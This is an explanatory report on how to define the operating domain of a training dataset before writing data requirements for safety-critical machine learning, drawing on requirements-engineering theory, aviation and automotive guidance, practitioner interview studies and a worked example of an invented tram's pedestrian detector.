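# Defining the Domain of a Training Dataset Before Writing Requirements for Safety-Critical Machine Learning

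## What the domain of a dataset is and how it differs from a requirement

A training dataset is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. Its domain is the part of the world those examples must represent: the conditions in which the system will operate, the objects the model must recognise, and the ways in which these vary together. In safety-critical engineering, where a failure can injure or kill people, a team needs to describe that domain before it can sensibly write requirements for the data, such as how many night-time images to collect or how accurately to label them. Much of the vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for and what its designers may assume about its surroundings.

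### How examples take over part of the specification

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that the computer follows. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for finding pedestrians in camera images, so engineers use supervised learning. They collect many images and give each one a label, which is the right answer for that image, such as a box around every pedestrian.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a French working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the railway company SNCF, describes the procedure in symbols. Each example is a pair (x, u), where x is an input and u is its label. The examples reflect a target function f, which gives the right answer for every possible input but which nobody can write down. The model is a function h_θ whose output depends on many adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. A loss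 function measures how far the model's output for x is from u, and the learning algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the total loss over the training set. In the setting the white paper considers, learning ends before the system enters service.

The result can still differ from f because no setting of θ comes close to f, the algorithm stops at a poor setting, or the training set is a bad sample of the possible inputs. Delseny and colleagues call the error caused by a bad sample estimation or generalisation error. A larger model or a longer training run does not supply the missing examples. Developers usually keep back labelled data as a validation set for tuning the model's settings and a test set for judging the finished model, but a test set drawn from the same bad sample will have the same gaps.

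Data essentially determines the behaviour of a learned component, as instructions determine the behaviour of a classical one. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) goes further and suggests that, in supervised learning, one could regard the data as detailed requirements for what the component should do.

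A dataset is at best a partial specification. A written rule such as "the motor shall not start while the door is open" covers every door and every start, but a dataset of 100,000 images specifies the right answer only for those images. Two models can agree on all of them and disagree on the next one, and nothing in the dataset determines which model is correct. To decide, an engineer needs a separate statement of what the images were supposed to represent.

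### Domain properties, specification and requirements

Requirements engineers worked out long ago what a specification depends on. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the best-known account in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), which separates three kinds of statement:

- Requirements (R) describe what people want to be true in the world once the system is running.
- Domain properties (D) describe what is true of the world whatever the software does.
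- The specification (S) describes what the machine must do, in terms of things it can sense or control.

The three belong together in one formula:

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls this form of argument a satisfaction argument. He adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with one another (contradictory premises entail anything). He also stresses that domain properties are descriptive, while requirements are prescriptive. Engineers can negotiate or weaken a requirement, but not a fact about the domain.

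A case that Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, takes over from Jackson makes the formula concrete. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and is especially dangerous in the air. In slightly shortened form, the statements are these:

- R1: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S1: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
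- D1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so it relies on D1 and D2. Under D1, pulses mean the wheels are turning, and under D2, turning wheels mean the aircraft is moving on the runway, so S1 delivers R1. Suppose D2 is false because the wheels slide on a film of water without turning. D1 still holds and the program still meets its specification, S1, but the aircraft is on the runway without reverse thrust.

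Something close to this happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing two people. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, recounts the inquiry's finding that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The real logic differed somewhat from the teaching version. The thrust reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears carried enough load, while wheel speed played a part in controlling the spoilers and wheel brakes. The pilot had banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The false domain property was therefore nearer to "an aircraft that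 has landed has its weight on both main gears" than to D2, but the argument fails in the same way. The logic was not the main cause of the accident, since the crew had chosen to land, too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind well above the permitted limit.

Testing the program against S1 would not have exposed the problem, since every test would have passed. In the standard terms, which Easterbrook uses, verification means checking that the program meets its specification, and that the specification meets the requirements if the stated domain properties hold. Validation means checking that the requirements and domain properties match the real world. Validation always involves judgement, and in this case it requires someone who knows about wet runways.

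### What changes when the component is learned

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the formula to machine learning and find both terms on its left-hand side weaker than before. S is often underspecified, because the behaviour comes from data, and D often stays implicit. Their demonstration is an automated braking system in a driving simulator, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. By varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing as well as the weather, they found scenes in which the car failed to brake properly. These included children who appeared small in the image, pedestrians crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They write such a failure as

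D′, S ⊭ R

where D′ is another version of the world that the system's stated limits still allow. The system is the same, and the requirement no longer follows. Extreme fog they treat differently, as a sign that nobody had drawn the limits of the domain properly in the first place.

The experiment covered only a few factors and gives no failure rates for real streets. The left-to-right cases are probably the most instructive, because few engineers would think to list crossing direction as a relevant fact about pedestrians.

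For a learned component, the dataset contributes to both S and D in the formula. The labels stand in for part of S, and the selection of images amounts to a set of claims about D, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a training set with no small children builds in the assumption that no small child will step into the road, but that assumption is never written down for a reviewer to question.

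The domain is kept separate from the dataset requirements because it describes real conditions, which the project team cannot negotiate. "Rain falls on this route at night" is a statement about the domain. "The dataset shall contain at least 5,000 labelled images of rain at night" is a dataset requirement, and a project manager may reasonably argue the number down to 3,000.

However, some limits of a domain are decisions. If an operator decides to suspend service in dense fog, the team can then assume that the tram does not run in dense fog. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions about how people and other parts of the world should behave, and points out that they may need enforcing, for example through a documented procedure. If the team leaves dense fog out of the dataset and nobody writes the procedure, the tram will still run in conditions the dataset does not cover.

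### Four things called "the domain"

The running example is an invented tram whose forward-facing camera feeds images to a learned detector. When the detector reports a person on or near the track, a conventional controller applies the emergency brake. R is roughly that the tram stops in time for people in its path. S consists of the controller's written rules and the behaviour the detector learns from its training data. D includes how far a tram slides on wet rails and how people near a track appear in camera images.

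Engineers on such a project could use "domain" to mean any of the first three rows below, and in practice they might mean the fourth.

| Term | What it is | In the invented tram project |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The conditions under which the whole system should work | Everything the tram may meet in service |
| ML operational design domain | The part of the operational domain that falls to the learned component, in enough detail to guide data collection | The same service as it appears to the detector through its camera |
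| Dataset domain | The conditions, objects and variations that one dataset has to represent, stated independently of any data already collected | What the training images, or the test images, must stand for |
| Dataset | The collected examples and their labels | The image files on the disk |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the upper two rows in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Aviation engineers already record a product's operating conditions, but not in enough detail for choosing training data. The description for the learned component therefore refines the system's description. It can add parameters that matter only to the sensor, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's, for instance with stricter weather limits, if the model performs well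 enough only within them. In exceptional cases, a range may be wider, because examples from beyond the system's limit can improve the model. EASA considers a correct and complete definition at this level a prerequisite for datasets of adequate quality.

The ML operational design domain belongs to a component, which usually has several datasets, each with its own domain. The operational design domain and a dataset's domain are easy to confuse because they largely coincide in a tidy project. But the tram team might buy images from another city to get more snow, and the domain of those images would cover only a small part of what the detector needs. Mattioli and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their "data set specification" is a list of attributes, derived from the operational design domain, that defines the variety the data must have and the conditions for collecting it. These attributes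 also cover variation within each class of object, which a list of weather and lighting conditions would miss.

Keeping the dataset domain independent of the dataset is more controversial. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) computes the operational design domain from data already collected. Experts usually write the domain down early in a project, and for complex environments they leave it incomplete, especially where parameters depend on one another in ways that are almost impossible to state beforehand. A domain computed from data can capture these dependencies, but it cannot on its own reveal gaps in the data, because a condition that nobody recorded will be missing from both the dataset and the computed domain. The method looks useful as a supplement to an independent description, but using it as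 a replacement would remove the standard against which the team has to check the dataset.

The car and aviation industries use different terms for the same conditions. Carmakers coined "operational design domain", or ODD, for the conditions under which an entire automated driving system should function. European aviation calls the conditions of the entire system the "operational domain", and EASA reserves "ODD" for the learned component in its concept paper. EASA still refers to the operational domain of an AI-based system in a 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The industries also describe these conditions differently. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast the scenario-based approach common for self-driving road vehicles with their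 own data-centric one. From here on, this report follows the aviation usage, with "operational domain" for the whole system and "ML operational design domain" for the learned component. What a car engineer calls the ODD of a vehicle therefore appears here as its operational domain.

### The order of the work

A team that has agreed on terms still needs a method for defining the domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, the European guidance makes the two domain definitions central but gives developers no further help in producing them. Each step below uses the results of earlier ones, but teams usually go through the steps more than once. Easterbrook regards requirements work as continuing throughout development, and EASA expects the definition of the ML operational design domain to go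 through several iterations.

1. Settle on a standard process for defining the domain before anyone writes data requirements.
2. Gather domain knowledge from experts, documents, accident records and hazard analysis.
3. Define the things that the model must recognise, which for the tram means deciding what counts as a person on or near the track.
4. Write the domain down as parameters, with their limits and dependencies.
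5. Derive the dataset requirements from that description.
6. Check the collected dataset against the domain, and revise whichever of the two turns out to be wrong.
7. Compare the data and its domain with what the safety standards ask for, such as EN 50128 for railways, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft.
8. Judge the domain-definition process itself against a standard.

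## Why projects need a standard process for defining the domain first

Engineers want a training dataset to be complete and representative, but a team can judge these properties only against a defined domain. Without one, the team cannot work out what data is missing. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, defines completeness partly as effective coverage of the defined input space.

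Representativeness is about proportions. Suppose the invented tram's detector misses 1% of people in ordinary conditions and 10% of people at night in rain. Its overall miss rate is

miss rate = Σ p(c) · m(c)

where the sum runs over all conditions c, m(c) is the miss rate in condition c, and p(c) is the share of people near the track whom the tram meets in that condition. If night rain makes up 2% of the test images, the tests give 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%. If it makes up 20% of encounters in service, the real figure is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%. The detector is the same and nobody has made a mistake in the testing. The test images cannot supply the 20%, which has to come from a description of where and when the tram runs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the general argument. Performance requirements depend on the joint probability distribution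 of inputs and right answers, and to characterise it engineers need, among other things, a well-defined and validated ML operational design domain from which to sample.

Safety engineers also have to show which data addresses which hazard. For example, the tram's detector might miss a child on the track at night in rain. If the domain description has entries for children, darkness and rain, the team can turn this hazard into a dataset requirement and then point to the images that meet it. Without those entries, the team has no common terms for linking the hazard analysis to the images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes an approach in which developers explicitly map each safety requirement and each aspect of the operating conditions to dataset requirements.

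None of this tells us whether real projects lack a stated domain, or whether a standard process would help them.

### What practitioners report

The most direct evidence comes from *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning in critical systems. (A runtime monitor is software that checks a model while it is in service.) Eight worked at five companies: a telecommunications firm, a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. The other two were academics with earlier industry experience. The interviewees' roles ranged from data scientist to functional safety manager.

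Two interviewers spoke to each person for 60 to 90 minutes. From the transcripts the researchers drew 117 statements about training data and 77 about runtime monitors, which they sorted into 17 challenges in six groups after discussing the themes with a focus group of 13 researchers. Only eight of the challenges, in three groups, concern training data:

- **Missing guidelines for data selection.** Four interviewees reported this. Teams often choose data by habits that nobody has properly documented. Six interviewees described missing requirements on variety and missing criteria for completeness.
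- **Unclear design domain.** Three interviewees gave this as a reason why training data is hard to specify.
- **Unsuitable safety standards.** Five interviewees said that the standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing learned models.

One developer recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third interviewee said that a requirement for images to contain a road didn't specify what kind of road. Heyn and colleagues classify these remarks under missing guidelines, but they are at least as much about the domain. Nobody can say how much of the data should show darkness without knowing how much of the driving happens in the dark. The count of three interviewees out of ten who had trouble with an undefined domain is therefore probably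 too low.

*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version and uses the same ten interviews, so it is not a second study of practitioners. It adds links between the challenges, such as one between an unclear design domain and missing guidelines for data selection. It also assigns most of the challenges to architecture views, which are separate descriptions of aspects of a system such as its operating context, data, model and safety. These descriptions have to agree with one another because, for example, a minimum image brightness in the data requirements can also serve as the threshold at which a runtime monitor raises an alarm.

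The researchers then drew seven implications for requirements engineering and put them to six people at a meeting of a related project on automotive perception. Five strongly agreed, and one agreed, that the field must provide better ways to specify the context, because data selection and completeness criteria depend on it. The other six implications got less support, and one respondent disagreed with each of two of them, so the group did not simply endorse everything. But the meeting was about requirements for perception systems, so the people there were likely to think that requirements matter.

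The links between challenges are weaker evidence because Heyn and colleagues inferred them from the wording of the interviews, and the direction of one link is unclear. The journal article calls the same challenge "design domain depends on available data" in a list and "data requirements depend on design domain" in a diagram. Both may well be true of the same company, but the first describes a team that defines its domain to fit the data it has, while the second describes the order that a standard process would impose.

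Ten interviews can show that a problem exists and what it looks like inside a company, but not how common it is. The researchers picked participants for variety and relied on company contacts to suggest them, so three out of ten does not translate into 30% of the industry. The interviews were also open-ended, so a participant who never mentioned the design domain may still have had an unclear one. The interviewers raised the topic of safety standards themselves, which may partly explain the higher count there.

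Later interview studies in this field are only somewhat larger. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) is based on sixteen interviews across thirteen organisations, and *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) is based on interviews with sixteen practitioners from nine organisations.

### Where the research effort has gone

*Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (2021) is a mapping study of automated driving, meaning that it counts and classifies the publications in that field. Rabe, Milz and Mäder took the first 40 results from each of four digital libraries, filtered these 160 down to 44, and added eight from the reference lists. They then sorted the 52 papers by development phase and by how the proposals were evaluated.

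| Phase | Papers | No evaluation | Qualitative evaluation | Quantitative evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain specification | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Data preparation | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model training and checking | 32 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Integration into the system | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The rows add up to more than 52 because some papers belong to several phases. Nine papers dealt with domain specification, and only one of them had a quantitative evaluation, compared with 23 of the 32 papers on models.

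Most of the nine papers are about hazard analysis, safety cases or safety requirements, which Rabe and colleagues put in the same phase as domain definition. The closest to domain definition in the sense used here is probably a proposal to develop a vehicle in stages, extending its operational domain a little each time to reveal unusual cases.

However, the search terms included "testing", "verification" and "simulation" but not "operational design domain", which would have favoured papers on checking models. The gap in evaluation can also be explained by the fact that researchers can quickly score a new model on a public dataset but have no equivalent test for a description of operating conditions. The figures cover papers from 2015 to 2020 in one industry, so they are best read as a record of that period.

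Three years later, *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) examined 126 studies of requirements for AI of any kind, published up to July 2023. Of these, 104 dealt with analysing requirements, 87 with eliciting them (finding out what they are), 77 with specifying them and 53 with validating them. Only 16 dealt with the requirements process as a whole, and four with tools. These results differ from those of Rabe and colleagues partly because the two reviews addressed different questions. Rabe and colleagues measured roughly what share of machine-learning research for cars goes to requirements, and a similar share cannot be calculated from the 2024 sample because every paper in it is about requirements.

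Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list the operational design domain as an existing specification technique in only one of the 126 studies, although a few of the newly proposed techniques also deal with domain concepts. They conclude that developers can adapt existing requirements techniques to AI, but that nobody has adapted the standard processes. Developers can still use interviews and scenarios, then, but they have no agreed order for using them or agreed point at which to stop.

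Requirements for machine learning have been studied widely enough that Martins et al. (2025), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems*, reviewed the existing reviews. Specifying data, however, is still an open challenge. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent surveys that confirm this, and adds that turning high-level requirements into requirements on data is difficult with current techniques.

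The newest mapping study, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Breda, Valle and colleagues searched five databases in December 2025 and kept 23 studies. Nineteen of these proposed or extended a method, two came with a tool, and five involved a company. Breda and colleagues see some growth in maturity over the years but no consensus on which approach to use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls requirements engineering the least studied phase of development. It also states that proposals specific to machine learning "remain weakly evaluated", but its source for this is an earlier mapping study whose coverage appears to end in December 2020.

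These reviews overlap with one another and with the interviews. Breda and colleagues include the 2024 article by Heyn and colleagues among their 23 studies, and Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues appear to include the 2023 version, so adding up the sources would count some evidence twice. Even so, none of the reviews describes a settled method for the step.

### Specifying data when training is exploratory

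*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that machine-learning practitioners mostly assume the data already exists, while safety engineering requires someone to first specify what data to collect and how good it must be. The report, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, recommends research on tools for writing such specifications and for collecting data to meet them.

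It also sketches a procedure in which the designers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much training data is needed and how it must vary. A separate team writes its own data requirements for verification and validation. The National Academies also suggest having several teams develop requirements independently, since close agreement between them would indicate that the requirements are valid.

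Many machine-learning engineers would object that this order is backwards, because nobody knows how many images of night rain a detector needs until they have trained one and watched it fail. Heyn and colleagues themselves describe training as an iterative process in which developers discover what data they need through experience and experiment. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a case study of a text classifier in the public sector, supports the objection. Quality thresholds for such systems are rarely known in advance, and requirements may depend on data that does not yet exist or has no labels.

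The National Academies accept most of this. Their procedure typically includes some exploratory collection and training before the designers fix any quantities. The designers plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of data, and extrapolate from it. Such curves often follow a scaling law, for example

error ≈ a · n^(−b)

where n is the number of training examples and a and b are constants that the team estimates from its trials. Suppose the tram team finds that the miss rate in night rain is 8% with 1,000 relevant images and 4% with 4,000. Quadrupling the data halves the error, so b is 0.5, and a target of 1% would need about 64,000 images if the pattern holds. The team could not have known that figure at the start.

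The objection holds for quantities and accuracy targets, but mostly not for the domain. The team will plot a curve for night rain only if somebody has already thought of night rain. Exploration can show how hard a condition is for the model, but it is much less reliable at showing that the condition exists. Like a domain computed from data, it can miss conditions that are absent from the data, and a pilot dataset collected in June contains no snow. But the team can write down on the first day, before it owns a camera, that the tram runs in winter.

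A first description of the domain will have gaps. For example, a team may discover from its pilot images that low sun on wet rails produces glare that nobody had listed. The National Academies therefore want engineers to combine bottom-up analysis of the data with top-down analysis of the operational domain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* also describes requirements as "not static" and says they emerge through repeated safety analyses.

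The team therefore defines the domain first and controls later revisions by numbering each version, recording why it changed, and reviewing the hazards and dataset requirements that the change affects. Adding glare to the list is then an ordinary correction. Removing snow because there are too few snow images is different, since the operator would have to restrict service in snow, as with dense fog. Without a written first version, nobody outside the data team would notice the removal.

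*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, also sets requirements before model construction and then iterates. This order is meant to avoid training a model only to find that its operating domain is too broad to make safe. That reason is plausible, but it concerns wasted effort more than safety.

The public-sector case study offers mixed evidence for a standard process. It reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for the classifier and found that the organisation had formalised only 40% of them, or about 38. Some of the rest may have been thresholds that nobody could know in advance. People knew the others but hadn't written them down, and a process that made them do so would have captured these. The system was not safety-critical, so a tram or aircraft project might well formalise a larger share.

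### Whether a standard process makes systems safer

The interviews and reviews are reasonably good evidence that teams neglect this step, at least for cars. They do not show that a standard process would make the teams' systems safer. That would take a different kind of study, one that compared projects that followed a standard process with similar projects that did not, and counted the hazards each group missed or the failures each had in service.

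None of the sources used here reports such a comparison. Heyn and colleagues asked about difficulties but did not measure failures. Rabe, Umm-e-Habiba, Breda and their colleagues classified publications, and the National Academies offer expert judgement. The simulated braking experiment by Bennaceur and colleagues comes closest to direct evidence, but it does not show that a standard process would have revealed the failures they found, because experts following a good procedure could still have overlooked crossing direction.

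A standard process could even do harm. The engineer who complained to Heyn and colleagues about ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, objected that for software it takes "a completely process oriented approach" and gives no failure rates. "Focus on processes instead of technical solution" is one of the 17 challenges. The journal version explains how this might damage data selection. A company with well-documented workflows can assume that they already take care of the data, so nobody works out a strategy for choosing it. A domain-definition process that produced only meeting minutes and signatures would deserve the same complaint. To be useful, the process must require a description that somebody can check against the world and the dataset.

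Yet the same researchers recommend more systematic processes for selecting data, which they expect to improve traceability and perhaps reduce the amount of data a project needs. Five of their six survey respondents agreed, and one was neutral. The two positions are compatible if the process specifies what the result must contain as well as who attends the meetings.

The process needs to be standard as well as careful, mainly because other firms and assessors have to use the resulting domain description. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* involved organisations including a carmaker, suppliers of safety-critical software, and companies that annotate images or provide data. A domain description has to keep its meaning as it passes between such firms, and an assessor has to be able to compare descriptions from different projects. If every firm defines its domain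 in its own way, one firm may mistake another's omission for a difference in style.

Using independent teams, as the National Academies suggest, would also be a fairly cheap way to test whether a standard process works. Several teams could define the domain of the same component, some with the process and some without, and researchers could then check which descriptions included the conditions that later caused problems in service. The results would be better evidence than another survey of opinion, though they would not prove that the process reduces deaths or injuries.

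## Gathering domain knowledge from experts, documents and hazard analysis

People tend to stop gathering (or eliciting) domain knowledge early if nobody has planned the work. According to Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes in *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, data scientists usually develop an intuition about a dataset informally and may learn only what they need for the task as they understand it. Their questions then depend on the data they already have.

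### Whom to ask and what to record

Starting with documents makes sense because experts have little time. A data scientist interviewed for *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) complained that domain experts are usually busy, take little part in the early phases, and often find the results unexpected at the end. A team that has already read the rule book, the timetable and the incident log can spend an interview on what those documents leave out.

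Accident reports from other operators are useful too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. A tram team can use that finding to ask whether people cross its own line away from marked crossings.

The interviews could then go in this order:

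1. **Operators.** Tram drivers and control-room staff know where people step onto the track, where drivers slow down without any instruction to, and when they last had to brake hard.
2. **Maintainers.** They know how dirty the camera window gets, whether the camera shifts after a repair, and which platform lights fail in winter.
3. **Safety engineers.** Their hazard analysis needs a description of the system and its operating conditions, which the first two groups help to supply.
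4. **Data scientists.** They know what a camera image loses and what a label can express. If they speak first, the available images may steer everyone else's answers.

This order is based on what each step needs as input, and nobody seems to have tested it against a different order. The last step should be a joint session. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues want the exchange to go both ways, because an expert who has some idea of how the model learns can judge which details affect it.

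Each session should leave a record that someone who was absent can use. Sangeeta Dey and Seok-Won Lee have developed a framework that offers a good model for one. It links a problem layer (the system's goals and risks) to a data layer (the characteristics of the data), with a further layer for evidence. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, reproduce its template for a data requirement. Besides a type, an identifier and a description, the template has four fields:

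- the evidence that the team should look for when it first explores the data
- the criteria for accepting that evidence
- a horizontal trace to related entries about the data
- a vertical trace to the goal or risk that explains why the entry exists

The team can record interview notes using the same fields as data requirements, although the notes are not yet requirements. It only needs to add who made each statement and whether that person saw what they described, heard about it or inferred it.

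### Twelve questions and what the answers change

Clemens-Sewall and colleagues offer twelve questions for data scientists to ask experts. They wrote the questions for data curation, which means preparing an existing dataset, so some apply only after the data has been collected. Those about the deployed environment are just as useful before collection.

| Question to the expert | What the answer can change |
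|---|---|
| 1–4. What is the task, how do people do it now, what are the limits of that, and how do they measure success? | Which errors count most, and so which performance measure the team optimises |
| 5. How does the measuring equipment distort the data? | The team applies a correction suited to that instrument |
| 6. What does a missing value mean? | The team deletes the record, fills the gap or keeps the gap as information |
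| 7. Which values, and which combinations of values, are possible? | The team corrects or removes impossible records |
| 8. Could a trained person do the task from this data alone? | The team combines features, or learns that an important one is missing |
| 9. Across which groups must performance be reliable? | The team measures each group separately, after adding labels for it if necessary |
| 10. Does every input in service resemble something in the data? | The team limits its performance claims to the part of the domain that the data covers |
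| 11. Which inputs are more or less common in service than in the data? | The team resamples the data to match |
| 12. Would the right answer in service differ from the label in the data? | The team moves the threshold for borderline cases |

Question 10 can expose a problem that curation cannot fix. If a system will operate in the Arctic Ocean but all the data comes from tropical seas, the team has no examples of sea ice and can measure performance only in ice-free water.

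The answer to question 11 leads to a calculation. Suppose the tram team has 10,000 images with the same mismatch as before: night rain makes up 2% of them but 20% of encounters, according to drivers and the timetable. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues recommend rejection sampling, in which the team keeps each image with a probability proportional to

p(c) / q(c)

where p(c) is the share of condition c in service and q(c) its share in the data. The ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10 for night rain and 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 for everything else. The team therefore keeps all 200 images of night rain but only about 800 of the other 9,800. It now has a representative set of 1,000 images for judging the model, at the cost of leaving 9,000 out of that set.

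The twelve questions are clear and wide-ranging, but Clemens-Sewall and colleagues do not report testing them with experts. All twelve also depend on what the expert can recall.

### Hazard analysis and the conditions experts forget

In hazard analysis, engineers systematically work out how a system could cause harm. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual sequence for cars. Engineers define the system and its operating conditions, list the situations it will meet, and look for deviations from the intended behaviour. They rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether somebody can still prevent the harm). Then they write a safety goal for each event and trace it down to individual components.

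The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a common technique for finding deviations. The team applies a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "late" or "other than", to an intended function. The data safety guidance of the SCSC, a British association for safety-critical systems, also includes guidewords for identifying risks in data. Another method, STPA, looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list a study that used STPA to elicit safety requirements for a learned perception component in cars.

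Guidewords are useful here because they do not depend on anyone's memory. In the invented tram project, the intended function is that the detector reports a person on or near the track in time for the tram to stop. Applying "late" to it gives the following chain:

1. **Harm.** The tram hits and kills a person.
2. **Hazardous event.** The detector reports the person too late for the tram to stop.
3. **Triggering condition.** The person walks out from behind another tram standing at the opposite platform, and the camera has no view of them until they are 10 metres ahead.
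4. **Domain parameters.** The description of the domain needs entries for whether a tram is standing on the neighbouring track, how far away a person first comes into view, and how much of the body is visible.

Before adding these parameters, the team has to check whether a detector could help at all. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With an invented delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² on wet rails, a tram travelling at 30 km/h needs about 27 metres. No training data will save a person who appears at 10 metres. At 15 km/h the tram needs about 8 metres, which leaves the detector roughly half a second to recognise a partly hidden person. The analysis therefore produces a speed rule for the operator as well as a condition for the dataset, and the condition makes sense only if drivers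 follow the rule.

A driver might well leave this situation out of an interview, because slowing down beside a standing tram has become a habit. To assign the exposure rating, the team also has to find out how often trams pass each other at stops, which it can get from the timetable. It will need that figure again when deciding how common such scenes should be in the test images.

Using the fields from Dey and Lee's template, the record of the session might look like this:

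| Field | Entry in the invented tram project |
|---|---|
| Description | People walk onto the track from behind a tram at the opposite platform and may first come into view 10 m ahead |
| Source | Hazard session, guideword "late"; two drivers have seen it happen |
| Evidence to look for | Pilot images with a standing tram and a partly hidden person |
| Acceptance criterion | Such images exist for every stop with two platforms |
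| Horizontal trace | Entries for platform layout and wet rails |
| Vertical trace | Hazard "person reported too late"; speed rule for passing standing trams |

### Finding a false assumption through obstacle analysis

Hazard analysis works backwards from a harm, while obstacle analysis starts with a goal and its assumptions and looks for conditions that would prevent the goal from being met. Bennaceur and colleagues include obstacle analysis in their framework for machine-learning systems, and their simulated braking experiment shows how it exposes a false assumption.

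They first draw a goal model, a diagram that breaks a high-level goal down into smaller ones and attaches the domain properties on which each depends. The goal of always detecting pedestrians depends on a property that they call *PedestrianVisible*. A program then generates scenes from a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining actors, surroundings and behaviour, and a driving simulator plays them out. When the car fails to brake properly, the engineers check whether the scene lies within the intended operating conditions. If it does, they look for a condition O such that

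D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

Here D(θ) is the domain with one particular choice of conditions θ, S is the specification, and R is the requirement. The obstacle O holds in that scene, and the requirement fails wherever O holds.

The failures with children and in bad weather show that this step can reveal ambiguities nobody would notice by reading an assumption. The detector consistently missed children, even with weather and clothing held constant. In moderately thick fog it was sometimes late to detect adults too, although Bennaceur and colleagues ran only five fog simulations for each group. From such failures they derived two separate obstacles. *AdverseWeather* contradicts the assumption that pedestrians are visible. *PedestrianSizeTooSmall* covers a child who is visible to a human driver in clear weather but takes up too little of the image for the detector. The word "visible" had covered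 both cases.

The retraining results support this diagnosis. Adding 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced the collision rate in the scenes that had failed from 100% to zero in normal weather, while adding 50 hand-labelled failures made almost no difference.

The search covers only what someone has written into the grammar. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that a dog running into the road or a pedestrian falling over would need new grammar rules. They also supplied the goals and assumptions themselves, so no driver or safety engineer tested the method.

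A team that doesn't yet have a detector can do part of the work on paper by negating each domain property and asking operators what could make the negation true. For example, "People near the track are upright" becomes "someone near the track is not upright", and a driver may then remember a passenger who fell or a teenager crouching to pick up a phone.

### Drawing what causes what

Experts often know why two things occur together, which a dataset alone usually cannot reveal. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* proposes that they draw this knowledge as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. The graph corresponds to a formula:

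p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

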